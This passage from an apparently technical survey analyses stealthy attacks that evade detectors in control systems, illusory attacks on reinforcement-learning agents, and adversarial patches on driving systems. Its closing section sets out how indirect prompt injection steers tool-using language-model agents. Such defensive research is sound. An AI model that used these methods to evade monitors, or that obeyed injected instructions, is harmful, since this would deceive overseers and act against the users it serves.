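$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.01005}{n}} \approx \frac{0.142}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This allows a shift of 0.142 for a single reading but only 0.0142 for each of 100.

Bai and colleagues instead limit the average divergence per reading as the record grows. Their definition is based on how fast a detector that catches nearly all attacks can reduce its false alarms. With a limit of $\epsilon$, the false-alarm probability cannot keep shrinking faster than roughly $e^{-\epsilon n}$. With a limit of 0.01005 per reading, the attacker can maintain a shift of 0.142 forever, while the total divergence grows without bound. The table gives the probability that an ideal detector catches this attack if it is tuned to the attack and has a 5% probability of a false alarm over the whole record.

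| Readings | Shift under the total limit | Chance of detection | Shift under the per-reading limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.142 | 6.6% | 0.142 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 0.142 | 11.6% |
| 100 | 0.0142 | 6.6% | 0.142 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 6.6% | 0.142 | 99.8% |

At ten readings a second, 1,000 readings take less than two minutes. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) object to the per-reading limit for this reason in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*. Their objection is right if the attack has to last and the detector keeps its records. A per-reading limit is more defensible when the detector discards old data or the attack is short.

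The total limit is somewhat stricter than necessary. The best detector's exact advantage against a single shift of 0.142 is about 5.7 percentage points, not 10. A shift of 0.251 would give it the full 10 points.

How much damage such a budget allows depends on what the attacker can write to. In Bai and colleagues' model, the attacker replaces the commands sent to the plant, while the sensors continue to report honestly. They measure damage as the average squared error of the filter's predictions, in units of the normal residual variance, and prove that an attack with per-reading limit $\epsilon$ can raise it by at most

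$$\left(\bar{\delta}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{m}\right)-1\right)m, \qquad\text{where } \bar{\delta}(x) = 2x+1+\log\bar{\delta}(x)$$

and $\bar{\delta}$ is the larger solution of that equation. For one sensor and a limit of 0.01005, this comes to about 0.21. In systems where the attacker's commands can produce any desired pattern of readings, an attack can reach the bound by adding carefully shaped random noise. A strictly stealthy attacker can't increase the error at all. This is reassuring, but it relies on honest sensors, which would register any large deviation.

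### Faking the whole scene

With control of the sensors, an attacker can do far more. Khazraei and colleagues study controllers that steer by camera images together with ordinary sensor readings. The plant (the machine under control) follows

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + Bu_t + w_t$$

where $x_t$ is its state, such as a car's distance from the lane centre, $f$ is how the state changes without control, and $w_t$ is random disturbance. An unknown function $G$ turns the state into an image, $G(x_t)$. The attacker replaces it with $G(x_t-s_t)$, the image that the camera would have taken if the state had been different by $s_t$. They shift the other readings to match.

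A simplified, one-dimensional case shows why this can work. Suppose that a deviation grows by 10% at each step if nothing corrects it, and that the controller subtracts 60% of the deviation reported to it. With honest readings, each deviation therefore shrinks by half. The attacker starts with $s_0=0.001$ and lets $s_t$ grow by 10% a step, exactly as the plant would. The controller then acts on the fake state $e_t = x_t - s_t$, which evolves as

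$$e_{t+1} = 1.1x_t - 0.6e_t + w_t - 1.1s_t = 0.5e_t + w_t$$

This is the same equation that governs the system in normal operation. The fake readings differ from a normal run's by 0.001 at the start, then 0.0005, and so on, so the total divergence stays tiny however long the attack lasts. The true state is $e_t+s_t$, and its hidden part passes 1 after 73 steps and 10 after 97.

A smaller $s_0$ makes the attack harder to detect and only delays the damage. Khazraei and Pajic prove more generally that if nearby states drift apart without control, and the controller brings them together exponentially fast, an attacker can push the state as far as they like with as little chance of detection as they like. A good controller helps the attacker because it quickly erases the initial difference between fake and normal readings. An unstable plant also helps because the hidden deviation grows faster.

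A pixel budget would exclude this attack because the false image may differ from the true one in almost every pixel. But the detector can't compare the two, since it never receives the true image.

The results depend on several assumptions, and each gives a defender something to check.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Deviations grow when nothing corrects them | The hidden deviation may stop growing or fade |
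| The controller corrects small deviations quickly | The initial difference between fake and normal readings may persist |
| The attacker can falsify every sensor that registers the deviation | An honest sensor reveals it |
| The attacker knows how the plant behaves | Part of the true deviation leaks into the fake readings |
| The attacker can produce the image for any fake state | Software may find flaws in the image |
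| The system is noisy | Any change to the readings is detectable in principle |

For linear systems, Khazraei and Pajic show how to find the smallest set of sensors that the attacker must control. The attacker doesn't need to falsify readings from sensors that don't register the growing motion, so protecting those sensors does nothing against this attack.

Khazraei and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they know during the attack. An attacker who can estimate the plant's state accurately may stay close to strictly stealthy. If the estimate has a persistent error, the proven limit on total divergence can grow with the length of the attack. An attacker with no estimate can let $s_t$ follow the plant's own equation, $s_{t+1}=f(s_t)$. In a nonlinear plant, this attack becomes less stealthy as the true state moves farther away, because the fake readings become less accurate. In a linear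 plant, the two methods are identical, so the attacker doesn't need the estimate.

For a linear plant with a camera-based state estimate, the bound on divergence grows with the largest error that the defender's vision software makes near the target state. Larger errors therefore weaken the attacker's guarantee, but they also make the controller perform worse when there is no attack.

### A pendulum and a car

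Khazraei and colleagues simulated two systems. In one, a controller balances an upright rod using a camera and an angular velocity sensor. The attack began by shifting the angle and the velocity by 0.001 each and drove the rod into the unsafe region. The residuals looked the same as in normal operation, both when the attacker's state estimate was off by up to 0.05 and when the attacker had no estimate.

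In the other, a car drives at 25 metres a second and a controller trained by trial and error keeps it in its lane. The attacker shifts the camera image sideways and falsifies the heading sensor. The hidden deviation starts with a heading error of 0.001 radians, which moves the car sideways by 2.5 cm a second. At that rate, the car drifts one metre in 40 seconds, and the drift continues for as long as the attack does. In 1,000 runs, a chi-squared detector and a CUSUM detector, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate, raised no more alarms under attack than before it. The CUSUM detector accumulates small deviations over time, so it should be better at catching a persistent shift.

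These simulations support the mechanism but are weaker evidence for the theorems. For the pendulum, the theorem requires a combination of constants to be below 0.057, but the published values give at least 0.083. For the car, Khazraei and colleagues report a product of 0.0106 against a limit of 0.032, but multiplying their published constants gives about 0.032, at the limit. Tighter estimates of the constants might satisfy both conditions. A system that fails its condition could still be vulnerable, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an attack to exist.

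### Illusory attacks

Many automated systems, such as reinforcement-learning agents, make decisions in sequence without an equation that describes their surroundings. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take after each observation. Earlier attacks on such agents usually limited how much the attacker could change each observation, a framework called the state-adversarial decision process. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, instead limit the divergence of the whole sequence of observations and actions.

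Their attacker picks a rule $\nu$ for falsifying observations that makes the victim's expected reward as low as possible, subject to

$$KL\big(\rho(\cdot)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot,\nu)\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\rho(\cdot)$ is the distribution of sequences that the victim experiences without an attack and $\rho(\cdot,\nu)$ is the distribution with one. A perfect illusory attack changes some observations but has a divergence of zero.

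They illustrate this with a one-step game. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, the victim's average reward is 1. An ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, which reduces the reward to 0 but also reverses how often the victim observes each state. Over 30 games, the victim would expect to observe A about 10 times but would observe it about 20 times.

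The perfect illusory attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The victim observes A with probability $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{3}$, the same as without the attack, so no analysis of the observations can detect it. Yet the victim earns only 1/6.

Bai and colleagues proved that a strictly stealthy attack does no damage, but they assumed untampered sensors. An attacker who writes the observations can preserve every statistic even though the observations no longer reflect the world.

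The attack depends on the victim receiving no independent information about its results. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that a deployed victim can estimate its reward only from its own observations and actions, which the attacker can manipulate. This assumption is realistic for many robots but less so for a trading system that checks its bank balance every evening, because a fall in average earnings from 1 to 1/6 would be obvious within a few dozen games.

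For larger problems, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the attacker with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first improves the attack for a given penalty on divergence, and the second raises the penalty if the divergence exceeds $\epsilon$ and lowers it if the divergence is below $\epsilon$. In the one-step game, the attacker did more damage as $\epsilon$ increased, and the measured divergence stayed close to the limit.

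On a range of standard reinforcement-learning tasks, conventional attacks were damaging, but detectors for unusual data could spot them. Illusory attacks were much harder to spot, so they did better against victims with these detectors. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that illusory attacks get around two separate defences because they can make large but normal-looking changes to an agent's observations. Training and smoothing can protect an agent from small changes, and detectors can catch large changes that look abnormal.

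Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran a small controlled study in which people looked for signs of an attack. Participants found illusory attacks significantly harder to detect than existing ones. The researchers attribute this to the false observations appearing to obey the laws of motion. The study is too small to support strong conclusions about trained operators.

Values of $\epsilon$ from different papers are not comparable. Khazraei and colleagues use it for a detector's advantage over guessing, Bai and colleagues for a rate of divergence per reading, and Franzmeyer and colleagues for the divergence of one whole sequence. If the victim plays repeatedly and keeps its records, a limit of 0.01 per game allows a total divergence of 1 over 100 independent games, so Franzmeyer and colleagues' budget behaves like a per-reading limit.

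They also reverse the order of the two distributions, which matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. If 1% of attacked sequences contain something that could never occur normally, and the rest look normal, the divergence is about 0.01 in Franzmeyer and colleagues' order but infinite in Khazraei and colleagues' order. Bounding the divergence in either order limits what the best detector can achieve, but the two bounds permit different attacks.

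### Ideal and deployed detectors

The ideal detector uses the exact distributions of readings in normal operation and under the attack. A real defender has only an approximate model of normal operation and, at best, a guess about the attack. An attacker who only has to evade the installed detector therefore has much more freedom than a divergence limit allows. In the earlier example, a total limit with $\epsilon=0.1$ allowed a shift of 0.0142 standard deviations on each of 100 readings. A zero-alarm attack on a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate allows a shift of 1.96 standard deviations, about 140 times as much.

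A defender who tests only against attacks within the divergence limit would badly underestimate the present danger. Those tests show only the damage that no better detector working from the same data could prevent. Finding out what an attacker could do today requires tests against the installed detector. If the damage possible within the limit is unacceptable, the defender needs another kind of protection, such as a sensor the attacker can't reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues likewise recommend protecting hardware and whole systems as well as building better detectors.

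The guarantee against every detector also holds only for detectors limited to the data in the model. In the car simulation, the detectors received the heading and the position that a neural network had extracted from the image. Khazraei and colleagues prove that a suitable false image exists, but not that an attacker can make one. Software that examines the image itself could catch the attack if shifting the picture leaves a smeared edge or if a recorded image shows the previous day's weather.

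### What the attacker has to know

The strongest attacks require extensive knowledge and access. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) compares two attackers. The first knows the plant, its exact state and the control commands. The second knows the plant and the controller, but has only an imperfect estimate of the state and can't observe the commands. The second attacker can still succeed, but only under additional conditions, and how stealthy the attack is depends on how accurate the attacker's knowledge is.

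The one-dimensional example gives an idea of the cost of a mistake. Suppose that deviations really grow by 11% a step, but the attacker believes it is 10%. The fake state then follows

$$e_{t+1} = 0.51e_t + 0.01s_t + w_t$$

and settles at about 1.7% of the hidden deviation. A hidden deviation of 10 would appear in the readings as 0.17. Whether that is enough to raise an alarm depends on the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the attacker can probably afford the error for some time, but if it is 0.01, the attack will be obvious long before then.

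Khazraei and Pajic show that, for a linear plant, the attacker needs to know only the matrices $A$ and $C$, not the controller, the filter or the current state. An attacker might learn the matrices from a manual or an identical machine.

Access is harder to obtain. Khazraei and colleagues concede that physical spoofing may not produce the required images, so the attacker would have to tamper with the camera's software or its connection to the controller. They cite cases of people installing custom firmware on Hyundai and Tesla systems. But an attacker with that much access might be able to send steering commands directly. A threat model should explain why the attacker can falsify every relevant sensor but can't send commands, or why they would rather steer through the controller, for example to delay the response.

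### Whether anything responds in time

Stealth matters to an attacker only if an alarm would stop them. Researchers generally assume that an alarm would switch the system to a safer mode, and many control systems do start a recovery procedure when the detector raises one. If the alarm is only written to a log that nobody reads until days later, the detector sets no budget for the attacker in the meantime.

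Even an automatic response takes time. In the one-dimensional example, the hidden deviation takes 24 steps to grow from 1 to 10. If 10 means a crash and the backup controller takes 30 steps to regain control, an alarm at 1 is too late. This attacker has to stay hidden only until the deviation reaches about 0.6, after which the backup controller can't regain control in time. The theorems require stealth at all times, which is more than many attackers need. A more realistic model would limit only the divergence they accumulate before the last moment when a response would still work. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to set off the alarm because the response itself does the damage.

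## Attack success measured by what the whole system does

An attacker who wants to shut down a plant can succeed by setting off an alarm, even if all the software works correctly. A model's wrong output can also have no effect on what the system does, because a later component compensates for it.

These cases show the difference between component-level success, in which the attacked model gives a wrong output, and system-level success, in which the whole system does what the attacker wanted or breaks a stated requirement. When software acts on a model's output, the threat model should define success at the system level. It also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on a person looking at the input.

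### What replaces the human label

A physical fact, a later outcome, a functional test or a stated requirement can each do the label's job.

| Replacement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical fact | A pedestrian is 30 metres ahead | Someone has to measure it with an instrument the attacker can't reach |
| Later outcome | The cardholder disputes a payment | It arrives late, and only for payments that went through |
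| Functional test | The receiver decodes the packet | It covers only what the test exercises |
| Stated requirement | The car stops before the line | Someone has to write it in measurable terms |

Later outcomes are weak evidence of whether a decision was right, and this matters most for attacks that cause wrong refusals. If a fraud filter blocks a genuine payment, there is no payment to dispute, so the data may never show that the filter was wrong.

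For a system that moves or spends, a stated requirement is usually the best choice. "Obey stop signs" becomes a condition that software can check, such as that the front of the car must not cross the stop line before the car has stopped. The condition applies to a whole run instead of a single image, and researchers measure how often an attack breaks it:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{runs that break the requirement}}{\text{all runs}}$$

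The failure rate under attack means little without the failure rate for runs with no attack. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises. With no attack, it crashed in 10 of 20 runs in which the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. If it had also crashed in half of those runs under attack, the attack would not have raised the crash rate.

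### Safety, integrity and availability

An attack can violate a system's requirements for safety, integrity or availability, or all three at once. A safety violation causes harm or breaks a rule meant to prevent it, as when a car runs a stop sign. An integrity violation makes the system serve the attacker's purpose instead of its owner's, perhaps without hurting anyone, as when a bank's software approves a fraudulent loan. An availability violation stops the system from doing its job or makes it too slow to be useful.

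The same attack can be classified differently depending on whether the classification describes the component or the whole system. A 2022 review of 53 papers on autonomous driving, also titled *SoK*, classifies attacks by their effect on the AI components. If an attacker makes a car perceive a permanent red light, the review counts an integrity violation, because the component's output is wrong. For the passenger, the attack is a loss of availability, because the car is stranded. The review uses that term only when a component stops giving timely, reliable output, for example when an attack forces a car to fall back on a human operator. Classifying attacks by their effect on the passenger is more useful for a system-level threat model.

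Threat models should count false alarms and forced safe stops as attacker goals. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes one such attack, in which altered pictures make an AI service refuse harmless requests. The measure of success can be the share of valid requests refused or the number of minutes a vehicle is out of service.

Defences can make such attacks easier. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector for attacks on a car's cameras and suggests that a detection could trigger a safe halt. In tests, the detector recognised every attacked image, so anyone able to blur the camera could reliably stop a car that halted at each detection. It also raised no false alarms on 1,780 ordinary images. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 600 would pass the same test about 5% of the time. At 20 images a second, that rate would cause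 two needless stops a minute.

Attackers can also reduce availability by delaying correct outputs. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) attacked two small vehicles and measured disruption by lost frame rate and added delay. Their denial-of-service attack slowed the system but barely changed the steering, so a test that measured only steering errors would have missed it. Delay is still a component-level measure, because whether it breaks a requirement depends on the vehicle's speed and the space available. In an extra tenth of a second, a vehicle travels 10 to 20 cm at these platforms' speeds of 1 to 2 metres a second, but about 1.6 metres at 35 mph.

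### The stop-sign study

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compares component-level and system-level success for three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. Each attack puts a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a car's object detector misses the sign. Earlier papers had counted the images in which the detector failed, but none had tested whether a car would drive past the sign.

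The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, along the path a car would take. They ran four now-dated detectors on the video (YOLO v2, YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN) and measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly dropped detections to match the measured rates. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of images at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.

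The remaining detections went to a tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, and then to software that planned the route and controlled the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues used components taken from real driving systems or modelled on them. They tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and ran each combination of attack, detector and speed ten times.

| Attack | Detector | Images in which the detector missed the sign | Runs that crossed the stop line |
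|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The 71.2% figure overstates RP2's effect because it is an unweighted average over the nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 never detected even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away.

| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed |
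|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–45 m (five ranges) | 100% | 99.9% to 100% |
| Average of all nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

An untouched sign would have scored 66.4% by the same measure. Between 10 and 20 metres, the pattern made the sign slightly easier to detect. Most of the apparent component-level success came from the detector's short range.

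The main results report that the unattacked car never crossed the line with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph or with YOLO v3 at 35 mph. However, a later comparison in the paper includes only cases in which the unattacked car never crossed the line, and it omits these three. This implies that the car sometimes did cross in those cases. For RP2, the result is reliable only at 25 mph.

### Tracking and braking distance

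Missed detections often had no effect because the car's tracker starts to follow a sign after a few consecutive detections and forgets it only after a run of consecutive misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software sets these thresholds at four detections and six misses. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of images between 15 and 20 metres. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is $0.096^6$, less than one in a million.

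The car also has to know about the sign only while it can still stop. At speed $v$ and with constant deceleration $a$, it needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, stops in about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. An attack that hides the stop sign only within that distance comes too late to make the car run it. To succeed, the attack must keep the tracker from following the sign until the car is too close to stop.

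The result therefore depends on how the car brakes. At 35 mph, gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared needs 36 metres, so the car has to register the sign from farther away, where it is easier to hide. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested gentler braking with the original FTE attack on YOLO v5, the car crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with another system's. With hard braking, it still never crossed the line. The claim that existing attacks cannot cause violations holds only for the cars in the main test.

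The simulation may also have overstated how well the car copes with missed detections, because it dropped each detection independently. Consecutive images look alike, so real misses probably come in streaks, as the wrong bits did in Kim and colleagues' Wi-Fi packets, and a streak of misses is what makes a tracker lose a sign.

### Designing the attack around the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in two ways. An attacker prepares a printed pattern by testing it on simulated signs of many sizes, and earlier work had sampled those sizes uniformly. A moving car sees a different mix. In a simple camera model, a sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed $v$ and $\eta$ images a second, the number of images $F$ taken by the time the sign reaches size $s$ satisfies

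$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

The sign appears small in the car's images for most of the approach. A quarter as many images show it 100 pixels wide as show it 50 pixels wide. The redesigned attack samples sign sizes in the same proportion.

It also concentrates on distances that can affect the outcome. The range begins where the detector can first pick up an ordinary sign and ends at the braking distance, because the car can't stop in time from any closer. Within this range, the original attacks hid the sign in 27% to 34% of images, while the redesigned ones hid it in 57% to 85%.

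| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points, though each rate comes from only ten runs. Sampling realistic sizes raised violations by 20 points when used alone, and concentrating on the important distances raised them by 28. The slowest car was the hardest to fool because the pattern had to keep working until the sign was about 10 metres away. Against YOLO v5 at 25 mph, the redesigned attack failed completely until the researchers also made the pattern smoother.

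Some attacks designed only for the component do cause harm, so a defender can't dismiss an attack just because its inventors never tested it on a whole car. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides a pedestrian. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one.

### Signs that a car remembers

Commercial cars can remember a sign for much longer than a tracker does. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, then drove the car past the spot. Three models still acted as if the sign were there and cleared it only after passing its location. The researchers call this spatial memorisation.

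It changes the arithmetic of an attack. To hide a sign, the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and memorise it. To make a false sign appear, the attacker needs to succeed only once. If there are $m$ independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

Over 20 moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment succeeds overall only about 12% of the time. An attack with just a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds about 88% of the time. Averaging over images would wrongly rank the first attack above the second.

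Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measured success rates. They based the number of moments on the car's speed and how quickly it memorises a sign. RP2's average success against the detector it was designed for fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while a false-sign attack from the same paper as SIB reached 87.6%.

The independence assumption makes these gaps larger than they are likely to be in practice. If a pattern either fools a car throughout the approach or never fools it, memory makes no difference, and a 90% hiding attack still works 90% of the time. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases.

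Memorising signs also makes a car less likely to miss a real stop sign but more likely to obey a fake one. It therefore hinders an attacker who wants to cause a crash but helps one who wants to halt traffic.

The researchers also tried to hide real signs from the four cars. They built RP2, SIB and FTE patterns against two publicly available detectors and tested them on five pairings of car and sign, for 30 combinations. Two combinations, both hiding the stop sign from the same car, succeeded in all three attempts, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

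Memorisation may explain some of the failures, as Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is thin. The attacks fooled only one model, which did memorise signs, and they all failed on the only model that did not. The patterns may just not have worked on the cars' detectors.

The low speed of the tests also favoured the defender. The cars approached from about 50 metres at 5 mph, the limit in the car park where the tests took place. That takes 22 seconds, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph, so each car had roughly seven times as many chances to memorise the sign as it would on a normal road.

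Success in these tests meant that the car failed to display the sign to the driver. This definition is reasonable for a system that only informs a driver, but not for one that stops the car itself. The tests don't show whether any car would have braked.

### Other safeguards in the car

A car can get a wrong distance or steering estimate and still avoid a crash if another part of it intervenes. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested this by writing errors directly into the output of OpenPilot's perception software. The errors were similar in size to those produced by earlier attacks. One attack changed the estimated distance to the car ahead by up to 38 metres, another changed the estimated curve of the road, and a third did both. Without safeguards, the simulated car had an accident in every run. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

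| Safeguard | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Machine-learning controller with clean data | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

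Emergency braking protects against false distances only if the attacker can't also falsify its input. A threat model should therefore list each safeguard and the sensors it uses.

Adding safeguards didn't always help. Against the combined attack, a driver alone prevented more accidents than a driver with emergency braking, because the braking system overrode the driver. In the distance attack, the machine-learning controller almost eliminated forward collisions, but the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8% of runs. Counting only forward collisions would have made this defence look successful.

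These results also show that a component's error alone is a poor guide to what the whole system will do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked OpenPilot's distance estimates on recorded video. The strongest attack produced an average error of 34 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres. In the simulation, errors of about that size led to an accident in every run or in none, depending on whether the car had emergency braking with an independent sensor. The simulation didn't use real cars or drivers, so its percentages are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting crash rates.

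### Driving in a closed loop

When a car on the road steers wrongly, its view changes, which may help it recover or make its next mistake worse. This is a closed loop, a setting in which the system's actions change its later inputs. Recorded video stays the same whatever the car does.

Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a closed-loop simulation. Each system uses one jointly trained model to turn sensor data into a driving plan. The three attacks affected only the cameras. The first blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, the second added ghost objects, and the third imitated electromagnetic interference.

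The researchers measured performance with a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. For example, hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7.

Constant blur reduced Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring only every eleventh image, about twice a second, still reduced it to 36. But a single score can hide which requirement failed:

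| Attack on Transfuser | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| Constant blur | 64.8% | 0.0019 | 0.13 |
| Constant strong interference | 0.26% | 1.0 | 0.26 |

The blurred car covered most of the route and incurred the same penalty as nine pedestrian collisions would. The car under interference got stuck after about three metres and committed no offence that the score counts. Their scores are almost equal, although the first result is a severe safety failure and the second is a loss of availability.

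Interfuser has a separate safety controller and usually lost less of its score, though constant blur still reduced its score from 74.24 to 1.47. It scored only 74.24 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under three of the interference settings, it finished the route without an offence and scored 100. Interference is unlikely to make a car drive better, so the higher scores probably reflect chance on the single route tested.

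### Hijacking without a crash

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack that succeeds only if the victim, an autonomous car, drives well. The attacker drives ahead of the victim, and a screen on the back of the attacker's vehicle shows patterns that make the victim steer left, right or straight on. A rear camera tracks the victim's response, and software changes the pattern if the victim strays from the attacker's route.

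The attack succeeds if the victim comes within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen destination before a time limit. In simulation, this happened on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving models. The attack worked less often on longer routes. With one model, it succeeded on 12 of 13 routes with one junction and 10 of 13 with three.

With that model, the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after only 73.3% of pattern changes, but the attacker still reached the goal on 87% of routes. RP2 had a similar component-level score, 71.2%, but caused no violations. The 73.3% and 71.2% figures measure different things, but an attacker who watches the victim can correct a failed attempt, which a pattern printed on a sign can't do.

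Sun and colleagues measure an attack's stealthiness by how normally the hijacked car drives. The hijacked cars ran no red lights, and they braked hard less often than unattacked cars on the same routes. At two of five stop signs, they broke the rules because they stopped behind the attacker but didn't stop again at the line.

The number of successful attacks depends on how the threat model defines the goal. When the researchers added a defence that smooths suspicious parts of the image, successes on a set of short routes fell from 13 of 14 to 9. In four of the five failures, the car completed 98% to 99% of the attacker's route before drifting off. These runs count as failures because the car missed the attacker's exact destination, but it still broke the owner's requirement that it follow its planned route, and the passenger ended up nowhere near their own destination.

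The physical evidence is more limited. In two indoor tests, a small model car that was supposed to go straight turned left or right in response to patterns on a phone screen. The tests support the claim that such patterns can change a car's steering, but they don't show that anyone could divert a full-size car through a city.

### What people might notice

The screen in this attack is in plain view, and Sun and colleagues argue that it could pass for mobile advertising. They want to hide the diversion from passengers and onlookers. Other driving papers from 2026 still use limits designed for the human eye. Sahu and colleagues restrict the ghost-object attack to a $p=\infty$ budget and note that the more damaging blur is easier for people to notice. Nguyen and colleagues also use norm-limited attacks, which they describe as imperceptible, and their attacker aims to avoid detection by operators,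 outside observers and monitoring software.

Their reason is that large deviations or obvious failures may lead an operator to intervene. This is a good reason to limit how strangely the car moves, but not how much the pixels change, because their attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software and can alter the camera's data after capture.

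## Language-model agents that act on content no person reads

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. An agent is a language model connected to tools, functions that let it search a mailbox, open a web page, run a program or make a payment. An attacker can usually mislead an agent without breaking into its software, because the agent's work includes reading what strangers write.

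### From a web page to a command

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the cycle that agents typically follow. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software reads that text and runs the tool. The result, such as an email or the contents of a file, goes back to the model as more input, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. Some agents receive screenshots and reply with mouse movements and keystrokes.

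The model processes all its text as one sequence. Markers show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, but there is no separate channel for instructions. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may follow it, and the software that runs the resulting command has no way to trace the command to its source.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will process for someone else. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) credits this definition to Greshake and colleagues (2023). The user is a victim of the attack, and the attacker may never communicate with the agent directly. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get forbidden output from the model.

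Hofer and colleagues write the agent's input as

$$x = C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})$$

where $x_{\text{fixed}}$ contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's text. The function $C$ puts that text where the agent will find it, for example in the body of an email. The attacker looks for the text that makes a chosen output $y^*$ most likely:

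$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \underset{x_{\text{adv}}}{\arg\max}\; P_\theta\big(y^* \mid C(x_{\text{fixed}},\, x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to an output. Unlike the standard rule for images, this formula has no budget $\epsilon$. The attacker's limits are $C$ and what the agent can do after it produces $y^*$.

### Why small changes are the wrong limit

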